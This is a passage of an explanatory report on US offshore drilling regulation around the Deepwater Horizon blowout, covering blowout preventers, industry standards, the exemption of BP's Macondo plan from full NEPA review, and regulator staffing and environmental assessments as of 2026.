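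Even a weekly test with the pipe out of the way could not show whether the ram would cut through pipe in an emergency. Consultants had warned the MMS about this. A 2001 report recommended fitting two blind shear rams to every deepwater preventer, and a 2002 report described a "grim picture" of the ram's chances of success. In 2003 the MMS decided not to require a second ram. It did require companies to show in their permit applications that the one they had could cut the pipe. But Frank Patton, the agency's drilling engineer in New Orleans, testified after the blowout that nobody had ever told him to look for that information.

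Overwork may account for some of this. Requests to modify wells in the New Orleans district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009, largely because of hurricane damage and companies' efforts to prevent more. By mid-2010 the office had a backlog of about 400. Engineers took turns answering calls at night, but the agency had told them not to open the permit database from home, so they sometimes made decisions without seeing a technical drawing. The evaluators found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals, though they thought it made mistakes more likely.

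Some companies took advantage of the disorganisation by "engineer shopping", or calling different offices until someone agreed. During the drilling moratorium in 2010, a New Orleans engineer told one company to wait for permission, so it called the Houma office, which approved the request. The New Orleans office then refused, but the company went ahead. The agency shut down the facility the next day.

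### How industry standards became federal rules

Many of the technical rules that MMS staff enforced came from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association. API committees drew up standards for equipment and working methods, and MMS officials routinely took part. Each standard was voluntary until the MMS made it legally binding by naming it in regulations, a method known as incorporation by reference. The agency could adopt a standard in whole or in part, or reject it. By 2010 it had incorporated 78 of about 240 offshore standards.

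Regulators have good reasons to use industry standards. Company engineers often understand new equipment before officials do. Writing a new offshore regulation also typically took two years or more, and one with an economic impact of at least $100 million could take more than five. Norway, which Americans often treat as a model for offshore regulation, also relies heavily on industry codes, which regulators and companies revise together.

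Norway's regulator, however, has the expertise to check what companies tell it. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council say it conducts drop-in audits with its own staff and independent researchers, and withholds consent if it thinks a company lacks the expertise to carry out its drilling plan. The MMS did not have enough qualified people even to review all the API's standards. One official said this had kept the agency from adopting more of them. The shortage thus left companies free to ignore many of the industry's own recommendations.

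The API also lobbied against binding rules, and the Committee on Energy and Commerce memo gives two examples. The first concerns cement, which later failed at Macondo. In June 2000 the MMS noted that its rules left companies to choose their own cementing methods, questioned whether this was working and asked for comments. The Offshore Operators Committee, which represented 70 companies, said it would oppose detailed requirements. In 2003 the MMS dropped the idea and chose to work with an API committee on voluntary guidelines instead.

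In this case the industry stated what it wanted and the agency did it, which comes close to the evidence Carpenter and Moss ask for. Politics may also have influenced the agency, because George W. Bush had become president in the meantime and wanted fewer obstacles to energy production. In 2001 he ordered agencies to assess whether significant new rules would harm energy supply. The API had sent the Energy Department draft language for that order, so the political explanation is not entirely separate from industry influence.

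The other example is a safety management rule that would have required companies to analyse hazards, assess the risks of changing equipment or staff, and keep their operating procedures up to date. The API had already published a similar programme as a voluntary standard. The MMS proposed a mandatory version in June 2009, after its officials had been considering one for nearly 20 years. The API and the Offshore Operators Committee objected, arguing that voluntary programmes worked best because they could "suit the corporate culture of each company".

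The programme was still voluntary when the Macondo well blew out. In October 2010 the Interior Department issued a binding rule that required companies to follow the API's own standard, which suggests that the industry had objected mainly to being compelled. However, the industry's 2009 comments cannot explain the previous 18 years of delay, and slow rule-making explains only part of the delay.

### Staffing in 2026

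The offshore regulators have shrunk again. Northey and Stevenson reported that the two bureaus Burgum merged in July 2026 had about 1,500 full-time staff under President Biden and about 1,000 by April 2026. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the total to 874. These figures include leasing staff and others, so they do not show how many inspectors have left. Meanwhile, offshore oil production reached a record 714 million barrels in 2025, according to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2026).

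The bureau's top official in Alaska warned in autumn 2025 that his office had too few people to oversee operations there even before the administration's planned expansion (Bikales 2026, *Federal safety regulator warns his office can't keep up*). According to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2026), the bureau has also carried out fewer checks of oil spill preparations since 2019, partly because it has fewer staff. It met its annual target for one important kind of unannounced exercise only once in seven years.

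Inspections seem to have held up better. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy found that the bureau carried out roughly as many in 2025 as in 2024, despite a long government shutdown, and issued fewer citations. Citations may have fallen because companies were complying better or because inspectors were less strict.

Senior staff still move between the regulator and the industry. Matt Giacona, the merged agency's acting director, was due to leave in September 2026 for Halliburton, the company that had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson (2026), in *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). The move does not show that he favoured the industry while in office. That same month the department's inspector general cleared an official over work involving his former oil-industry employer. The inspector general's independence was in question because the administration had installed a political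 appointee in the office, but the office's former head said the outcome "seems legitimate" (Newhouse (2026), in *Interior watchdog clears official over agency work*).

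## How BP's Macondo plan was excused from a full environmental review

In spring 2009, the MMS approved BP's exploration plan for Macondo without studying what a blowout there would do to the Gulf. Officials relied on a roughly 30-year-old rule that exempted most such plans in the region, and on studies that covered much larger areas and considered only much smaller spills.

### Three levels of review

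The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions before they decide. Alexander (2011), in *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress, describes three levels of review:

- An **environmental impact statement** is the fullest. An agency must prepare one for any major action that will significantly affect the environment, compare the alternatives and invite public comment on a draft.
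- An **environmental assessment** is shorter. Agencies use it when they are unsure how serious the effects will be. It ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to prepare a full statement.
- A **categorical exclusion** requires neither document.

An exclusion does not apply in "extraordinary circumstances". The Interior Department's list of these includes significant effects on endangered species and unknown environmental risks. If officials find one and cannot avoid it, they must prepare at least an assessment.

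Agencies may also use tiering, which means relying on an earlier, broader review when deciding on a specific project. A study of the whole Gulf can cover the effects common to all drilling there, so that later reviews can focus on what is different about each site.

### From the whole Gulf to one well

The White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) traces the reviews that led to Macondo. The Council oversees how agencies apply NEPA.

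| Date | What the MMS was deciding | Level of review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | National leasing programme for 2007–12 | Impact statement |
| April 2007 | Eleven lease sales in the western and central Gulf | Impact statement |
| October 2007 | Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo block | Assessment |
| March–April 2009 | BP's initial and revised exploration plans | Categorical exclusion |
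| May 2009–April 2010 | Four drilling permits | Categorical exclusion |

In the impact statement for the national programme, the MMS assumed, based on past spills, that a large spill would release 1,500 barrels from a platform or 4,600 from a pipeline. For the eleven lease sales, it modelled a spill of 4,600 barrels and concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before reaching shore and do "minimal" harm.

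The MMS modelled no larger spill, although it estimated a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one spill of over 10,000 barrels in 40 years, more than twice the size of the one it had studied. The estimate covered pipelines and tankers as well as wells, so it was not a forecast of a blowout.

The MMS also knew of a far worse accident, the 1979 blowout of Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in the Gulf that leaked between 10,000 and 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. The agency discussed the damage from Ixtoc but left the spill out of its probability estimates because it had happened outside US waters.

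In the October 2007 assessment, officials considered only whether anything important had changed since April. They decided that nothing had, and issued a finding of "no new significant impact".

When BP submitted its exploration plan in February 2009, MMS reviewers checked the site for shipwrecks, marine sanctuaries and sensitive seabed features. They did not analyse a blowout, because the agency had dealt with spills at the lease-sale stage. BP later revised the plan to change how far the rig's anchors would spread. The MMS excluded both the original and revised plans from a full environmental review.

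The drilling permits qualified for a separate exclusion because an approved exploration plan already described the well. The MMS took nine days to approve the first permit and four to approve the second. It approved the last two on the days BP submitted them, 15 March and 15 April 2010. Both of those applications changed a well that the agency's overworked engineers already knew, so same-day approval does not prove carelessness.

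At each stage, officials relied on an earlier review, and the earliest reviews covered huge areas and small spills. Courts had let agencies keep such early studies general, expecting closer scrutiny later. In a 1984 case about drilling off Alaska, a federal appeals court accepted a lease-sale study that left out a spill of 100,000 barrels, reasoning that more information would be available once companies had explored or planned production. Alexander points out that the MMS's reviews should have become more exacting as drilling approached at Macondo, but that the agency carried out no further environmental analysis.

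### The estimates left out of the review

BP had given the MMS a much larger estimate in its exploration plan, which put the worst case at Macondo at 162,000 barrels a day. At that rate, the well would have released the 4,600 barrels the agency had estimated in about 40 minutes. The plan also cited BP's regional spill response plan to show that the company could handle 300,000 barrels a day.

One group of MMS staff compared BP's worst-case spill estimate with the response capacity it claimed, while another group handled the environmental review. The Council found neither figure in the agency's environmental or decision documents. Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling*, a commentary on the Council's report, concluded that the agency's left hand "did not know (or care)" what its right hand was doing.

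BP's worst-case spill figures also needed checking. Alexander notes that the exploration plan gave 300,000 barrels a day as the worst case for a different block, while the regional response plan gave 250,000 as the worst case for an exploratory well. BP did not describe how a blowout at Macondo might unfold. Federal regulations required such a scenario, but the MMS had waived the requirement for many Gulf plans in 2008.

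The agency had examined deepwater blowouts more carefully in a May 2000 assessment. It warned that stopping one might require a relief well, which is a second well drilled to regain control of the first, and that few rigs could work at such depths. It estimated the whole operation could take 60 to 120 days. BP capped Macondo in mid-July 2010, about 12 weeks after the explosion.

In 2009, anyone at the MMS could have combined that estimate with BP's worst case to get a spill of roughly 10 to 19 million barrels, compared with the about four million that reached the Gulf. The calculated range is an upper limit, because the flow from a blown-out well often falls as pressure drops or the hole collapses.

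The 2000 assessment also recommended more research into deepwater blowouts. But the officials who approved it called an underwater release "a very low-probability event" and concluded that drilling decisions did not need to wait for the research. In 2007 the MMS cited a Norwegian experiment showing that oil released in deep water would rise to the surface, and inferred that ordinary clean-up methods would work. It did not draw on several other studies published since 2000, or carry forward the measures for preventing and containing spills that it had proposed evaluating.

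### Whether the exclusion shows capture

Critics of the exclusions used at Macondo have a reasonable case, because the exclusions predate most deepwater drilling. The Council dates them to 1981 and 1986, and Alexander traces the one for exploration plans to guidelines that a predecessor of the MMS issued in 1978. Companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. The Macondo well lay under nearly 5,000 feet of water, a depth at which companies had begun drilling only in the late 1990s.

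The MMS had revised its list of categorical exclusions several times, according to the *Notice of Intent To Conduct a Review of Categorical Exclusions* (2010) from BOEMRE, the agency's immediate successor. This exclusion had therefore not survived because everyone forgot about it, and keeping it spared companies a possible source of delay.

The exclusion had an exception for "relatively untested deep water". Officials could argue that the exception no longer applied because the industry had drilled thousands of deepwater wells, although nobody had yet had to stop a major deepwater blowout in the Gulf.

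Congress had also been more lenient with the Gulf than with other regions. In 1978 it told the Interior Department to treat at least one development plan in each offshore region as a major federal action, but exempted the Gulf. Legislators apparently wanted to limit "bureaucratic redtape" where companies had been drilling for years. Alexander suggests that the exclusion may have come from this exemption, although the law did not mention exploration plans. That would fit Carrigan's view that the MMS was following political demands, unless the industry had obtained the exemption from Congress.

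The same law gave the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, which was too short for a full impact statement. In 1976 the Supreme Court had excused another agency from preparing one because it faced a 30-day deadline. The Council said the MMS might have had some discretion over when a plan was complete, and therefore over when the 30 days began. The deadline explains why Macondo had no impact statement, but it doesn't explain the lack of an assessment, because the MMS prepared assessments for exploration plans in the Arctic and other areas under the same limit. The number of plans in the Gulf may be part of the reason Macondo had none.

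According to Alexander, the MMS appears to have followed its own procedure if no extraordinary circumstance applied. But one may have applied, because the agency's own assessment predicted that activity under Lease Sale 206 would kill 181 sea turtles over 40 years, all from protected species. The records for BP's plan discussed possible exceptions only for archaeological remains and for seabed communities that live on chemicals instead of sunlight.

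Tiering was lawful too, but it did not justify an exclusion. Exclusions are meant for activities that have no significant effects, not for those whose effects an earlier study has already described. No court had ruled on whether this exclusion was legal, and the Council chose not to judge whether the MMS's reviews of Macondo were adequate.

Officials may have believed that a disaster was too unlikely to study. By the agency's figures, about seven wells per thousand blew out, and only about a fifth of blowouts spilled any oil or drilling fluid. Legal Planet also criticises the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Environmental Protection Agency and other bodies for letting the MMS's spill estimates pass. These other bodies did not depend on oil companies as the MMS did, so their failure to object forcefully suggests that an agency could make the same mistake without being captured.

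The exclusion therefore helped the industry and left the public without a proper account of the risk. To show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, critics would also need evidence that companies secured or maintained the exclusion. Alexander's history points instead to Congress and the agency's own routine.

### What a fuller review could have changed

A full review would probably not have stopped BP from drilling. As Legal Planet explains, the government could block a plan at that stage only by showing that it "would probably cause serious harm or damage". A severe but unlikely blowout would not easily have met that test.

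A full environmental review also probably would not have prevented the mistakes that caused the blowout. Officials would have finished it about a year before the companies chose the cement mixture and misread the pressure test, and an environmental study would not normally have covered cement mixtures or pressure tests.

A full review might have improved the response to the spill. In 2000 the MMS was considering a rule to make companies show that they had access to a rig for drilling a relief well. A review that took seriously BP's figure of 162,000 barrels a day would have strengthened the case for such a rule, and for having equipment ready to cap a well at that depth. It could also have examined the effects of using chemical dispersants on a massive spill, effects the MMS had considered only for much smaller spills. Better preparation might have shortened the spill, but it would not have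 prevented the deaths on the rig.

### Reviews since the spill

In its August 2010 report, the Council called for careful reviews of individual deepwater projects, including the effects of unlikely but catastrophic spills. It also told the agency to reconsider its exclusions and to keep asking Congress to remove the 30-day limit. The government had already restored the requirement for blowout scenarios in June.

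The same day, Michael Bromwich, then head of the successor agency, told staff not to use exclusions for deepwater drilling like the Deepwater Horizon's, according to the Interior Department's *Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited* (2010). The Council expected deepwater exploration plans to receive environmental assessments instead.

Exploration plans were still receiving site-specific environmental assessments in 2026. For example, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) completed its *Site-Specific Environmental Assessment of Exploration Plan No. N-10270* (2026) on 5 August. LLOG wanted to drill one well in 4,198 feet of water in Mississippi Canyon, the same part of the Gulf as Macondo. The company estimated a worst-case discharge of 336,100 barrels a day, more than twice BP's figure for Macondo, and said that a relief well would take 96 days. BOEM checked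 the discharge calculation and included both the discharge and relief-well estimates in its assessment.

The 30-day limit still applies, but officials have gained time before it starts. LLOG first submitted its plan on 21 May, but BOEM did not treat it as formally submitted until 24 July. The bureau finished the assessment 12 days later.

BOEM still did not analyse a catastrophic blowout in detail for this well. LLOG's figures would mean a spill of about 32 million barrels if the flow rate stayed constant, although the company thought the hole might collapse within days and greatly reduce the flow. BOEM described a spill like Deepwater Horizon as "not reasonably foreseeable" and referred readers to a general 2021 study of catastrophic spills. Officials now have far more information than in 2009, but they still rely on a broader document for the worst case.

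BOEM also assesses development plans, which the old exclusion had covered. In March 2026 it completed the *Site-Specific Environmental Assessment of Development Operations Coordination Document No. N-10256* (2026), on a BP proposal for six wells in up to 6,085 feet of water. BP estimated a worst-case discharge of 45,000 barrels a day. After considering public comments, the bureau found no new significant impacts and did not prepare an environmental impact statement.

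The Interior Department, meanwhile, decided not to carry out a NEPA review of its proposed leasing programme for 2026 to 2031, which includes 34 lease sales, some in new areas off California and in the High Arctic. Every earlier programme since 1980 had referred to such a review, according to E&E News' *Interior skips NEPA analysis for offshore drilling expansion*. The department called the review discretionary. Dropping it may be lawful, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2009 that it was too early to challenge a programme's environmental review before any leasing. But it leaves more of the work to the reviews of individual lease sales and wells.
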